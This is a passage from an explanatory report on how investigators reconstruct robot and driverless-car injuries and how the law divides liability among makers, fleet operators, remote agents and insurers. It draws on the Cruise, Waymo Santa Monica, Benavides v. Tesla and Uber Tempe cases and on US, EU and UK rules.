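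The investigator should therefore send the company a written notice the same day, telling it to keep all records about the robot from an hour before the injury until several hours after it. The notice should list staff rosters, screen recordings, phone calls and internal messages as well as the robot's logs. Contractors that run a support centre or the mobile network need their own notices.

Next, the investigator records the exact software version and asks for copies of that version, the settings and map the robot was using, and the software running on the fleet server. If its other robots need an urgent fix, the company should send it without waiting for the investigation to end. But it has to keep the old version and leave the robot involved unchanged, or nobody will be able to replay the event.

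### The minimum record

| Item | What it helps to establish | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Raw sensor data and video | What was really there | Robot, then the company's servers |
| The software's interpretation and plan | What the software took it to be, and what it chose to do | Robot and manufacturer |
| Motor commands and measured motion | Whether the machine did what the software ordered | Robot |
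| Outside commands, each with its sender and a unique number | Whether a person or server intervened | Fleet operator |
| Prompts, the agent's screen and the answers | What the agent knew | Support centre, sometimes a contractor |
| Link delay and lost messages | How old the agent's picture was | Fleet operator and mobile network |
| Interlock and emergency-stop state | Whether a safety mechanism acted, failed or was off | Robot's safety controller |
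| Software version, settings and recent updates | Whether other robots have the same fault | Manufacturer |
| Bystander video, emergency calls and medical records | A check on everything above | Police, neighbours and hospital |

With these items, the investigator can work backwards from the motion. If a delivery cart rolls into a pedestrian, its wheel sensors will have recorded when it began to roll. The investigator finds the motor command that started the wheels, then the plan that produced the command, then whatever prompted the plan. In the Austin school bus case of 12 January, that search would lead to one word from a remote agent. If nothing in the record explains a motor command, the recorder may have missed something or the robot may have an undisclosed layer. If the wheels turned without a command, the fault is probably mechanical or electrical.

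### Why 400 milliseconds can reverse the blame

The robot and the fleet server each timestamp events with their own clock. If the clocks differ by 400 milliseconds, a human command and a software decision can appear in the wrong order. In the examples below, the car's clock is right and the server's is wrong.

| What really happened | Command left the server | Car began to move | Time the server recorded for the command | Who appears responsible |
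|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent told the car to go | 10.00 s | 10.25 s | 10.40 s (clock fast) | The software alone |
| The software moved the car, and the agent's command came too late to matter | 10.20 s | 10.00 s | 9.80 s (clock slow) | The agent |

An uncorrected quartz clock that runs fast by 20 parts per million gains 1.7 seconds a day, or 400 milliseconds in less than six hours. The investigator therefore has to measure the difference between the clocks as close to the time of the injury as possible.

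One way is to use a message and its reply. The car sends a message at *t*₁ by its own clock, the server receives it at *t*₂ and replies at *t*₃ by the server's clock, and the reply reaches the car at *t*₄. The server is then ahead by

*θ* = ((*t*₂ − *t*₁) + (*t*₃ − *t*₄)) ÷ 2.

This assumes that the message and the reply take equally long. If they took 300 and 80 milliseconds, the delays Motional reported to Senator Markey's office, the calculated offset would be wrong by 110 milliseconds. The investigator should therefore give the offset as a range and, if two events are closer together than the uncertainty, report that their order is unknown.

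A better approach avoids comparing clocks. If every command has a unique number and the robot records when it received and acted on each one, the robot's clock alone can establish the order of events. To match outside video to the robot's data, the investigator needs a moment that both captured, such as the impact. A security camera that records 15 frames a second can fix that moment to within about 70 milliseconds.

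### Cruise, 2 October 2023

The most serious failures in the Cruise case came after the car hit the pedestrian. According to NHTSA's *Consent Order*, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco knocked the woman into the path of the driverless car, which braked but still hit her. The car stopped with her underneath, then moved again and dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review its response to the collision. According to Fortune's report on the review (2024), the car's software had classified the collision as a side impact and begun to pull over. The Department of Justice says the car did not detect anyone underneath it. Pulling over makes sense after a scrape with another car, but not when a person is trapped underneath. The raw sensor data matters because an investigator who had read only the software's interpretation would have found a side impact and a suitable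 response.

What Cruise told federal regulators took a month to become complete:

| 2023 | What NHTSA received |
|---|---|
| 3 October | A video call in which staff do not describe the dragging, and the part of the video that shows it fails to play |
| 3 October | A full video recording, followed by a written report that omits the dragging |
| 11 October | A second written report that omits it |
| 3 November | The first written report that describes it |

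The review found that Cruise had intended to play the whole video to city, state and federal officials on 3 October, but that connection problems interrupted it in some meetings. According to Cruise's summary of the findings, more than 100 employees already knew about the dragging, and staff let the video "speak for itself". Even if the interruptions were accidental, they didn't prevent Cruise from describing the dragging in its written reports.

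Smith (2024) pointed out that the law firm's clients included both Cruise and its owner, General Motors. He noted that the review quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but contains nothing about GM's. The review is therefore weak evidence about GM's role, but it is stronger evidence of Cruise's omissions, because those findings hurt the client and Cruise later admitted to prosecutors that it had filed a false report. It is better to rely on the original review, which Cruise (2024) announced in a filing with California's utilities commission, than on news coverage of it. Luu compared the review with five news stories and concluded that the reporters who wrote four of them had probably not read it.

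Cruise lost its California permit and recalled all 950 of its cars, according to Newsday. It also paid $1.5 million to NHTSA, a $500,000 criminal fine and $112,500 to the utilities commission, but these penalties cost it far less than losing the permit did.

The car's movement and Cruise's incomplete disclosure were separate failures. The woman was already in hospital by 3 October, so a full report that day would not have prevented her injuries, and better software would not have fixed Cruise's reporting. When the company reviewed its earlier reports, it found four others that needed more detail about what its cars had done, all from low-speed crashes without severe injuries.

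The remedies were also separate. The recall dealt with the software, and the consent order required a plan to improve Cruise's reporting procedures. A good rule for any robot is to stay still after touching a person until someone has confirmed that nobody is underneath or caught, unless staying is clearly more dangerous.

The order also required Cruise to report regularly on miles driven in each postcode, software updates, known traffic violations, and the results that would make it shrink its service. An assessor needs this information from every fleet, but NHTSA obtained it from one company, Cruise, after it had broken the rules. GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business less than three months after the order, so the reports cannot have covered much driving.

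### Santa Monica, 23 January 2026

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives a preliminary account of a collision in Santa Monica, in which an empty Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school at about 8:30 a.m. The girl got out of the last car in a queue of five, went round its front and crossed quickly behind a stopped Chevrolet Suburban. The Waymo car, travelling at 17 mph in the opposite direction, braked and hit her with its front right corner. She fell, then walked to the kerb. The car stopped almost immediately, still in its lane.

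A remote agent in Michigan called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, where it stayed until police arrived. The girl had minor injuries and did not need an ambulance. Waymo contacted NHTSA the same day, according to the Santa Monica Daily Press article *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo-student collision near elementary school*.

This response was much better than the one in San Francisco, but the situation was also easier because the girl had walked clear of the car, whereas the woman in San Francisco was hidden beneath it. NTSB does not give the time between the 911 call and the instruction to move, or describe what the agent checked first. NHTSA is investigating both the response after the impact and the car's behaviour near the school. Moving a car disturbs the scene, so the agent should first save the car's position and a view of its surroundings.

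The case also depends on precise timing. The speed limit at the point of impact was 25 mph, but a 15 mph zone ended about 40 feet before it, a distance a car covers in 1.6 seconds at 17 mph. The Waymo car may have been speeding in the zone, or it may have left at 15 mph and accelerated gently. Matching its speed record to its position would show which. Investigators also have video from a school security camera, so they don't have to rely on Waymo's recordings alone.

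### What federal law requires companies to report

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) sets the current deadlines for reporting crashes. It has applied since 16 June 2025 to companies that NHTSA names, of which there were 106 in May 2026. The order covers a crash if the automation was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it.

| Result of the crash | Automated vehicles (Levels 3 to 5) | Level 2 cars |
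|---|---|---|
| Death, trip to hospital or airbag deployment | 5 calendar days | 5 calendar days |
| Collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | 5 calendar days | 5 calendar days |
| Vehicle towed away | 5 calendar days | No report for this alone |
| More than $1,000 of property damage | 15th of the next month | No report |
| Less damage, but the vehicle crashed alone or struck something | 15th of the next month | No report |

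The deadline runs from when the company hears of the crash, even if from an unverified news story. The Santa Monica collision qualified for a five-day report because the girl was a pedestrian, although she didn't go to hospital. For five-day reports, the company must send important new information by the 15th of the following month.

The maximum fine is $27,874 per violation per day, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations. At that rate, one false report left uncorrected for 31 days, as Cruise's first report was, could cost about $864,000. That fine is small for a company with thousands of cars, so the threat to its permit matters more.

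The 30-second rule could leave out some crashes that happen during remote driving. If a remote driver has been in control for a minute, with the automation off, and then hits someone, the company could argue that it doesn't have to report the crash. Slow manoeuvres out of a dead end can easily last that long. NHTSA should require companies to report any crash during a remote session, however long it has lasted.

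None of the order's three reporting requests requires companies to preserve logs, so a company could report on time even if the robot had already overwritten its video. The order also applies only to vehicles made mainly for public roads, so it excludes mowers and humanoids.

The reports contain errors too. NHTSA acknowledges on its crash-data page that companies have confused Level 2 systems with fully automated ones. According to Electrek, Tesla wrote in its report on a June 2026 crash in Austin that its car "came to a stop" before another car reversed into it, but listed its own car's movement as "Backing" in a separate field. Readers could not have noticed the contradiction if Tesla had withheld the narrative.

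### Tesla's withheld narratives

A company may ask NHTSA to keep three parts of a report confidential: the version of the automation, whether the vehicle was within its approved operating conditions, and the narrative. For about a year, Tesla was the only operator of automated vehicles to withhold every narrative, according to Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes*. Waymo, Zoox, Avride and May Mobility published detailed accounts.

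The Washington Post sued for Tesla crash records under the Freedom of Information Act. Tesla argued that rivals could use the data to "assess the efficacy" of its hardware and software, The Drive reported. In 2026 a federal judge largely agreed, ruling that the narratives and version data could stay confidential because disclosure would cause competitive harm, but that NHTSA had not shown such harm from releasing data on operating conditions, according to Mealey's *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records* (2026).

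The following month, Tesla released all 17 of its robotaxi narratives anyway. Most of the crashes were other drivers' fault, so withholding them had made Tesla's record look worse than it was. But the narratives also revealed the two earlier crashes under remote control, including one ten months before in which a remote driver had steered a car into a fence.

Tesla's change may not extend to its private cars. In their letter of 16 June, Senators Markey and Blumenthal complained that Tesla still routinely withheld details of crashes involving Full Self-Driving. Their source dates from November 2025, before the robotaxi release, so it doesn't show what Tesla was doing by June. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026), sent in March, Tesla asked NHTSA to keep marked information about eight reported crashes confidential.

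When a company makes such a request, the information becomes confidential immediately and stays so until NHTSA decides on the claim, according to the Department of Justice's *Greenspan v. DOT* (2025), a summary of a court ruling. The agency ordinarily decides within 20 working days, but the information remains confidential even if the decision takes longer.

### How much should stay secret?

Tesla's argument has some merit. Crash details sorted by software version could show a rival which problems a company has solved. Staff may write less frankly if they expect everything they write to become public. An account of an injured child can also reveal who the child is.

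People outside the company also need to learn from a crash. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* argues that narratives help safety researchers and the public understand how crashes happen. Tesla already knew about its July 2025 fence crash when another remote driver hit a barricade the following January, so publishing crash narratives might not have prevented the second crash. But city officials and other companies would have learned that remote drivers were hitting fixed objects at under 10 mph.

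Companies can share most of that lesson without revealing much about their software. Outsiders need to know who or what commanded the motion, how fast the robot was going, what it hit and what it did next. NHTSA could require companies to report these facts in public fields and let them withhold the software version and the details of how the robot chose its path. If NHTSA had required a field for movement after the first contact, Cruise would have had to either disclose the dragging or give a false answer.

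Public reports also need checking. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), NHTSA kept the order unchanged and declined to require independent verification, because it would delay reports and add work. The agency already compares reports with police records, news stories and complaints, and can investigate further. These are good reasons not to delay the first report, but an auditor could check a sample afterwards. NHTSA expects about 5,425 reportable crashes of automated vehicles a year. If 5% of the reports left out something important, checking 59 at random against the original logs would have a 95% chance of finding at least one. If the sample cast doubt on a company's reports, the auditor would need to check more of them.

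The agency plans to turn the order, which otherwise expires in April 2028, into a permanent regulation. That would be a good time to add the sample audits and a duty to preserve logs.

### Data recorders for cars, and almost none for home robots

A report can only be as complete as the data the machine saved. US federal rules don't require carmakers to install crash recorders, but they set standards for the ones carmakers do install. These recorders must save their data when the car's speed changes by about 5 mph within 0.15 seconds, or when an airbag deploys. Hitting a pedestrian may not meet either condition. A 2,200-kilogram car that hits a 35-kilogram child at 17 mph loses less than 0.3 mph from the impact itself. Driverless cars record far more, but mostly because their developers want the data.

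Other rules come closer to what an investigator of a robot fleet needs:

| Place | What the rules require | What an investigator may still lack |
|---|---|---|
| California | Automated vehicles save sensor data from at least 30 seconds before a collision, and the data must survive for three years | The state's statute sets no minimum for the time after the collision, when the Cruise car dragged the woman |
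| European Union | Every new car has a crash recorder | It records the car's motion, not a remote agent's prompts |
| UN rules for automated lane keeping | A second recorder notes when the system turns on or off and when it starts an emergency manoeuvre | Times need be accurate only to within one second |
| Germany | Driverless vehicles store outside commands, network delay, software status and the state of safety systems | The list doesn't include the remote supervisor's screen |
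| China | A mandatory recorder standard has applied to new automated models since January 2026 | It covers road vehicles only |

Germany's law is the best model because it covers the command path as well as the vehicle. It also requires data storage after near-accidents and when the technical supervisor intervenes, so investigators can learn from events in which nobody was hurt.

Home robots and humanoids have no general equivalent, because the logs that the EU's Machinery Regulation will require are only for authorities. After an injury in a kitchen, the family may have the robot while the maker holds nearly everything that explains its movements.

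A basic recorder would be cheap. Storing fifty measurements of joint position, force and commands a thousand times a second, at four bytes each, takes about 17 gigabytes a day, which fits on an ordinary memory card. Video raises more problems in a home, mainly over privacy. The robot could overwrite its video every few minutes, but keep the minute before and the minute after it touches someone unexpectedly, falls or has its emergency stop pressed.

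The record should also include the sender of every outside command and stay readable if the robot loses its connection. The owner and the injured person should both be able to get a copy without the maker's permission, since the maker's software or staff may have caused the injury.

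## Deciding who pays for physical harm

Who pays when a robot injures someone depends on which legal claim the injured person brings, because each claim requires different proof. Even a complete record of what made the robot move doesn't settle the question. Details vary between countries and between American states, so the outline below follows the common pattern.

### The possible defendants and what a claimant must prove

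The most general claim is *negligence*. The claimant must prove that the defendant had a duty to take care, took less care than a reasonable person or company would have, and so caused the injury. Employers must also pay for an employee's negligence at work, even if they were careful themselves (*vicarious liability*), which matters because a remote agent on an hourly wage can't afford to compensate someone for a broken hip.

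A *product defect* claim concerns the robot, not anyone's conduct. The defect may be in how the maker built that robot, in the design of every robot of that model, or in the warnings. Florida courts use two tests for whether a design is defective, according to the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026). Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the risk-utility test, the claimant must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger.

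*Strict liability* means the defendant pays even if it was careful. Product liability is usually strict, but the claimant still has to prove a defect. Some laws go further and make a person pay for any injury that an activity causes, as German law does for the keeper of an ordinary car.

| Possible defendant | Usual claim | What the claimant must prove | Common difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Product defect | The robot was defective and the defect caused the injury | The maker holds the evidence |
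| Software developer | Product defect or negligence | The same, or careless design or testing | American courts disagree on whether software alone is a product |
| Fleet operator | Negligence | Careless staffing, upkeep or choice of route | The operator may have followed the maker's instructions |
| Remote worker and employer | Negligence, for which the employer pays | A careful agent would have answered differently | A bad screen may explain the mistake, and a contractor may have little money |
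| Network provider | Negligence | The provider owed the pedestrian a duty and breached it | Short delays are normal, and providers' contracts limit what customers can recover |
| Owner | Negligence | Careless use, upkeep or modification | The owner may control very little |
| Attacker | Deliberate harm | Who sent the command | The attacker may be impossible to find, and liability insurance rarely covers deliberate harm |

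### A wrong answer over a slow link

Suppose a delivery robot waits at a crossing because a parked van blocks its view. It sends a remote agent a picture and a request to confirm that the crossing is clear. The agent overlooks a man at the edge of the picture and answers "Yes". The answer arrives four seconds late because the mobile link is congested, and by then the man has walked more than 5 metres and is behind the van. The robot sets off without checking how old the answer is, brakes too late when the man appears, and breaks his hip.

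The man can argue that a careful agent would have seen him. If he proves it, the contractor that employs the agent has to pay. The contractor might reply that its screen cut off the edge of the picture, which would shift attention to the screen's designer. The fleet operator is a separate company in this example, so it doesn't automatically pay for harm caused by the contractor's staff. The man would have to show that the operator itself was careless, perhaps because its logs had recorded late answers at the same crossing for weeks.

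His claim against the manufacturer is probably the strongest. A rule that discards answers more than two seconds old would have kept the robot at the kerb and cost almost nothing to add, which makes it the kind of alternative design the risk-utility test requires. If another company wrote the software, the man can often sue both, and the manufacturer can then try to recover its payment from the developer.

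The network provider will probably pay nothing, since it never promised the pedestrian a fast connection and a robot designer should expect delays. The restaurant that owns the robot didn't control it. This version involves no attacker, but the investigator has to rule one out by checking that the command came from the agent's account and session.

An injury can have several necessary causes. The man would have been safe if the agent had answered "No" or the robot had discarded the late answer. He might also have been safe if the link had been fast, because the robot could have crossed before he arrived. A defendant therefore can't avoid liability just by showing that someone else also made a mistake.

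Changing one fact at a time moves the responsibility:

| Changed fact | Who becomes more likely to pay | Evidence that matters most |
|---|---|---|
| No human answers, and the robot sets off by itself after a minute | Manufacturer, for a design that treats silence as permission; operator, if it employed too few agents | The timeout rule and the staff roster |
| An intruder sends the "Yes" | Attacker; manufacturer or operator, if the security was poor | The command's signature and earlier security warnings |
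| An update that discards old answers came out three weeks earlier, but this robot lacks it | Whoever controlled the installation | Release date, delivery attempts and any refusal |
| The restaurant fixed an advertising panel over the robot's side sensor | Restaurant; manufacturer, if it could have expected this and the robot should have detected the blockage | Photographs, the manual and the sensor's own fault log |

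A manufacturer can still be liable when a hacked command causes a robot to injure someone. Courts often hold that a stranger's crime breaks the link between a company's carelessness and the injury, but not when the company should have guarded against that kind of crime, such as a takeover through a shared password.

### Dividing an award of $1 million

Suppose a court values the man's injury at $1 million. It assigns 45% of the fault to the manufacturer, 25% to the operator, 20% to the support contractor and 10% to the man, who was looking at his phone. The agent gets no separate share, because the contractor pays for the agent's mistake.

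Under *several liability*, each defendant pays only its own share, so the man goes without any share a defendant can't pay. Under *joint and several liability*, he can collect the whole $900,000 from any one defendant, which then has to recover the others' shares and takes on the risk that they can't pay.

| | Everyone can pay | Contractor bankrupt, several liability | Contractor bankrupt, joint and several liability |
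|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer pays | $450,000 | $450,000 | $579,000 |
| Operator pays | $250,000 | $250,000 | $321,000 |
| Contractor pays | $200,000 | $0 | $0 |
| The injured man bears | $100,000 | $300,000 | $100,000 |

In the last column, the manufacturer and the operator divide the missing $200,000 in proportion to their fault. They chose to work with the contractor, or could have insisted that it carry insurance, whereas the man had no say. This justifies making them cover the shortfall, even though they reasonably object to paying for another party's bankruptcy.

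Some places use a mixture. California generally makes defendants jointly liable for economic losses, such as medical bills and lost wages, but only severally liable for pain and suffering. If half of the man's award were for economic losses, the bankruptcy would cost him $100,000 in California instead of $200,000. An operator that wants to protect the public and itself should require every contractor to insure its share.

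### Benavides v. Tesla

*Benavides v. Tesla* is the best-known recent verdict that divides responsibility between a person and driving software. George McGee was in the driver's seat of a 2019 Model S with Autopilot, a Level 2 system that required his constant attention.

On 25 April 2019, McGee dropped his phone while driving his Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside it. The crash killed her and severely injured him. Tesla argued that McGee was the only cause because his foot was on the accelerator and he was overriding the cruise control. The judge left that question to the jury, partly because McGee had testified that he expected Autopilot to avoid the collision (Stempel, 2025, *Tesla Fails to End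 Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash*).

In August 2025 the jury put 67% of the fault on McGee, who had already settled, and 33% on Tesla. It valued the losses at about $129 million, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, so Tesla's share was $42.6 million. The jury added $200 million in *punitive damages*, which punish a defendant instead of compensating anyone, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million.

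The victims in this case were bystanders, which made a large difference. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) points out that most people killed in Autopilot crashes have been the drivers. In most states, a driver who was 67% at fault would have received nothing. A pedestrian hit by a delivery robot is much more like Benavides and Angulo than like McGee, the driver.

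The dispute over evidence lasted more than a year. Moments after the crash, the car had sent Tesla data on what its sensors detected and its planned actions. Tesla maintained that it had never received the data. In October 2024 the plaintiffs' expert recovered a copy from the car's computer, along with proof that the upload had succeeded, and Tesla then accepted that the data had been on its servers all along. The plaintiffs wanted the judge to punish Tesla by treating the defect as proved, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025).

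Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* that Judge Beth Bloom found too little evidence that Tesla had withheld the data on purpose, but ordered the company to repay what the plaintiffs had spent recovering it. They also describe testimony from a member of the Autopilot team that someone at Tesla had probably taken action to delete the company's copy. Tesla's lawyer called the company "clumsy" and denied any impropriety.

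Both sides could use the recovered data, which showed the car detecting a vehicle about 170 feet ahead. If the car had immediately braked firmly, at 6 metres per second squared, it would still have hit the SUV, but at about 27 mph. The plaintiffs also maintained that the radar had detected the SUV from more than 350 feet away. An attentive driver who saw it at that distance and took 1.5 seconds to react could have stopped just in time. The data therefore support the jury's view that both McGee and the car could have prevented or reduced the harm. But the jury still had to decide whether a 2019 car should have braked for something outside its lane.

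In its post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) argued that no car on sale in 2019 could have prevented the crash and that the fight over data had prejudiced the jury. Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, according to Insurance Journal (2026), and Tesla appealed. Business groups and Florida's attorney general filed briefs supporting Tesla in July 2026, when the appeal was still pending.

The amount is also in dispute. The attorney general wants the court to limit the punitive damages, if any survive, to three times Tesla's share of the compensation. That would cut the total to about $170 million. Tesla says a pretrial agreement would reduce it to $172 million, but the plaintiffs read that agreement differently, according to Lincoln Daily News' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million in Autopilot crash* (2025).

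### Blaming the last human

McGee paid for his part through a settlement. In an earlier case, prosecutors charged the person behind the wheel with a crime but did not charge the company that had designed her job.

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, had been looking at her phone. The NTSB found that the software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never correctly predicted her path. Uber had also switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving and supervised its safety drivers poorly. The board named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's failures as contributing factors.

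Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash. In 2019, a county prosecutor found no basis for charging the company. Another prosecutor charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

Vasquez was clearly at fault, because watching the road was her job. But people are bad at watching a machine that almost never needs them, and only Uber could have changed the job or left the emergency braking on. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame as the front of a car absorbs an impact. Remote agents are at risk of ending up in the same position. The agent who answered "No" in the Austin school bus case did make a mistake, but had no part in designing a question that combined two facts.

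### Claims against fleets and robot makers

Several disputes since then have ended in private settlements. According to press reports in 2024, Cruise paid between $8 million and $12 million to the woman its car had dragged, several times as much as all its fines combined. Tesla settled a case in June 2026 over a pedestrian's death involving Full Self-Driving, and another that September over an Autopilot crash that killed the driver, according to IT之家's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026). Both Teslas had human drivers. When a case settles, victims are paid sooner and avoid an appeal, but no court rules on how to divide fault between software, remote staff and their employers.

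Other robot cases can involve several people. In June 2025 the cyclist Jenifer Hanki sued Waymo in San Francisco after a passenger in one of its cars opened a door into her path. She alleged that the car's system for warning passengers about cyclists had failed. The injury could have happened without a driving error, and the passenger may share the blame.

In 2025, technician Peter Hinterdobler sued Tesla and the robot maker Fanuc for $51 million over injuries from an industrial robot arm at Tesla's California factory. American workers usually can't sue their employer for negligence, because workers' compensation pays a fixed benefit instead, so an injured worker often sues the robot's maker. In November 2025, Robert Gruendel, the former head of product safety at the humanoid robot company Figure, alleged in a lawsuit that Figure had fired him after he warned that its robots were strong enough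 to fracture a skull. Figure disputed his account. Gruendel's lawsuit is an employment claim, but a written warning like his could help prove negligence and support punitive damages if a Figure robot later injured someone.

### The new European directive

Like the plaintiffs in Benavides, most of these claimants need evidence that the company holds. The European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, is the most ambitious attempt to address this problem. It covers products put on the market from 9 December 2026. (Older summaries give the start as "after 9 December", but a correction made it a day earlier, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).) Earlier robots generally remain under the 1985 rules, unless a later update changes them so much that they count as new products.

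*EU Product Liability Directive Reform* (Pliauskaite, 2024) explains that software is now a product in its own right, whether it runs on the robot or in a data centre. The man with the broken hip could therefore bring a defect claim against a separate software developer without proving carelessness. If the manufacturer and the developer are both liable, he can collect the full amount from either.

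Under the old rules, a maker could often avoid liability by showing that the defect didn't exist when it sold the product. It can no longer do so if the defect comes from software or updates within its control, or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety. It isn't responsible when an owner refuses an update it has supplied. According to EUbusiness, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control takes on a manufacturer's liability. That rule would probably cover a restaurant that installed its own driving software in a robot, but not one that added an advertising panel.

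A claimant must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link. Chambers' *Defective by design* explains that once the claimant has presented enough facts to make the claim plausible, the defendant has to hand over relevant evidence. A court can also require the company to present that evidence in an understandable form, so a million lines of unlabelled logs would not be enough.

The court must presume a defect if the defendant fails to disclose the evidence, the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of injury, or the product obviously malfunctions in ordinary use. The court can also presume the defect, the causal link or both if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows they are likely. The defendant may rebut any of these presumptions.

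The judge in Florida wouldn't treat the defect as proved because the plaintiffs hadn't shown that Tesla withheld the data deliberately. The directive's presumption doesn't depend on intent, so a company that can't find its own logs is in nearly the same position as one that hides them. This gives companies a strong reason to keep good records. The presumption could be harsh on a small maker whose server failed, though the maker can still try to show that the robot was safe.

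The directive has a large gap for robot fleets. It covers manufacturers, importers and some sellers, but not a company that only operates robots made by others. It also covers digital services that a robot needs to function, if the maker controls them. It isn't clear whether a human agent's answer counts as part of such a service. If it doesn't, the man must rely on national negligence law for his claims against the operator and the contractor.

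A separate AI Liability Directive would have made it easier to obtain evidence and prove causation in those negligence claims. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025 because no agreement was in sight. A claimant may therefore have strong rights against the robot's maker and much weaker ones against the company that put three agents in charge of 300 robots.

### Which countries are ready

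Member states had until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Reed Smith's count from late summer 2026 found most of them behind:

| Stage | Member states |
|---|---|
| Finished | Hungary, Croatia, Lithuania |
| Draft law prepared | Belgium, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Italy, Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia, Sweden |
| First steps only | Austria, Bulgaria, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia, Romania |
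| No known public progress | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain |

Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands expected to adopt their laws in the autumn, so an insurer should check each country again before relying on this list. If a state is late in adopting its law, an injured person generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company. They have to argue that the court should interpret existing law in line with the directive, or claim compensation from the state for the delay.

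National versions also differ. Finland will not let makers escape liability by arguing that nobody could have discovered the defect when they released the product, while Germany generally keeps that defence. This difference could matter a great deal when a neural network fails in a way no one had seen before. Finland and Sweden have also proposed wording that could make the presumptions easier to trigger for complex products. Compensation for pain and suffering still depends on national law.

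### Britain sends the claim to the insurer first

Under Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer pays the injured person directly. The victim generally doesn't have to prove that the vehicle was defective, so they don't need its source code or an expert in neural networks. The insurer can then recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. It has the money and motive to pursue a carmaker, and it sees patterns across many crashes.

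Compensation still falls if the victim was partly to blame. The insurer can refuse to pay an insured person who was injured because of a prohibited software change, or because they failed to install an update they knew, or should have known, was critical to safety. It must pay anyone else who is injured, but can then recover the money from the insured person.

The scheme depends on Britain's unfinished system for authorising self-driving vehicles. It covers only road vehicles, so a pedestrian injured by a pavement robot would have to prove negligence or a defect.

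### Three proposals for driverless fleets

*Strict operator liability* would extend the British approach by making the fleet operator pay for every injury its robots cause, less any share due to the victim's own fault. The European Parliament proposed something similar in 2020 for operators of high-risk AI systems, including companies that provide continuous remote support. The best argument for it is that the operator chooses the streets, the staffing and the number of robots, and can spread the cost over every delivery. An injured person would need to prove only that the robot caused the injury, and could be paid before anyone worked out whether software or a tired agent chose the movement.

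Critics reply that strict liability would treat robots more harshly than human drivers, who pay only when at fault. The penalty is smaller if the robots are safer. On Waymo's figures, human drivers have about 3.8 injury crashes per million miles and its cars have 0.7. If human drivers are legally at fault in half of their crashes, they pay for 1.9 per million miles, while Waymo would pay for 0.7 if it were liable for every one of its own. Strict liability would cost a fleet more than human drivers pay only if its safety advantage were small, and such a fleet has a weaker case for expanding.

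A *negligence standard for software* would treat autonomy software like a human driver. If a careful person would have stopped at the red light and the robot didn't, its company was negligent, whatever the code was designed to do. Koopman and the law professor William Widen have argued for this approach. It uses rules that judges and juries already know, and a dashboard video may be enough to prove the case. Ryan Abbott, another law professor, adds that once machines became safer than people, companies would have a reason to automate, because they would no longer pay for accidents that a careful person couldn't have avoided.

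The weakness of comparing a robot with a careful person is that robots fail in ways people don't. A vehicle that stops dead in a motorway lane because a server is down clearly fails the test, since no careful driver would do that. But if a humanoid with cameras on every side hits a child behind it that it could have avoided, the comparison would excuse it because a person couldn't have seen the child. Courts could raise the standard to that of a careful robot, but they would then need the technical evidence that the comparison with a person was meant to avoid. The comparison also works poorly for remote help, since software that followed a plausible answer from a remote helper may have behaved reasonably even though the system as a whole did not.

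Supporters of *ordinary product liability* can argue that the law already works because it puts the cost on the company that can repair the same defect in every robot, without charging anyone for accidents that no sensible design would prevent. In its brief for Tesla, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce warns that broader liability would lead companies to leave out safety features for fear of lawsuits over the features' limits. That concern is serious for driver assistance, where a feature that prevents many crashes can still encourage a few drivers to look away, but it is less convincing for a driverless robot, which has no driver to blame and can't work without the feature.

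The greater problem is that lawsuits are slow and expensive. Benavides's family sued in April 2021 and won in August 2025, with the appeal still to come. Few lawyers would take a broken-wrist case worth $60,000 if the experts alone cost $150,000. Florida's state-of-the-art rule also fits robots badly, because it judges a design by what was possible when the maker built the product, but the maker of a connected robot can keep improving it for years afterwards.

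The best arrangement for fleets combines the first proposal with the third. The operator should pay the injured person first, without proof of fault, and then recover the money from the manufacturer if the robot was defective or from a contractor if its staff were careless. "Operator" should mean whoever controls the command path. This is usually the company running the fleet for delivery robots, and the manufacturer for a mower in a private garden, because the mower's owner may not know that a server can start the blade. The negligence standard remains useful afterwards, when the companies argue over their shares of the cost.

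### When one fault injures a hundred people

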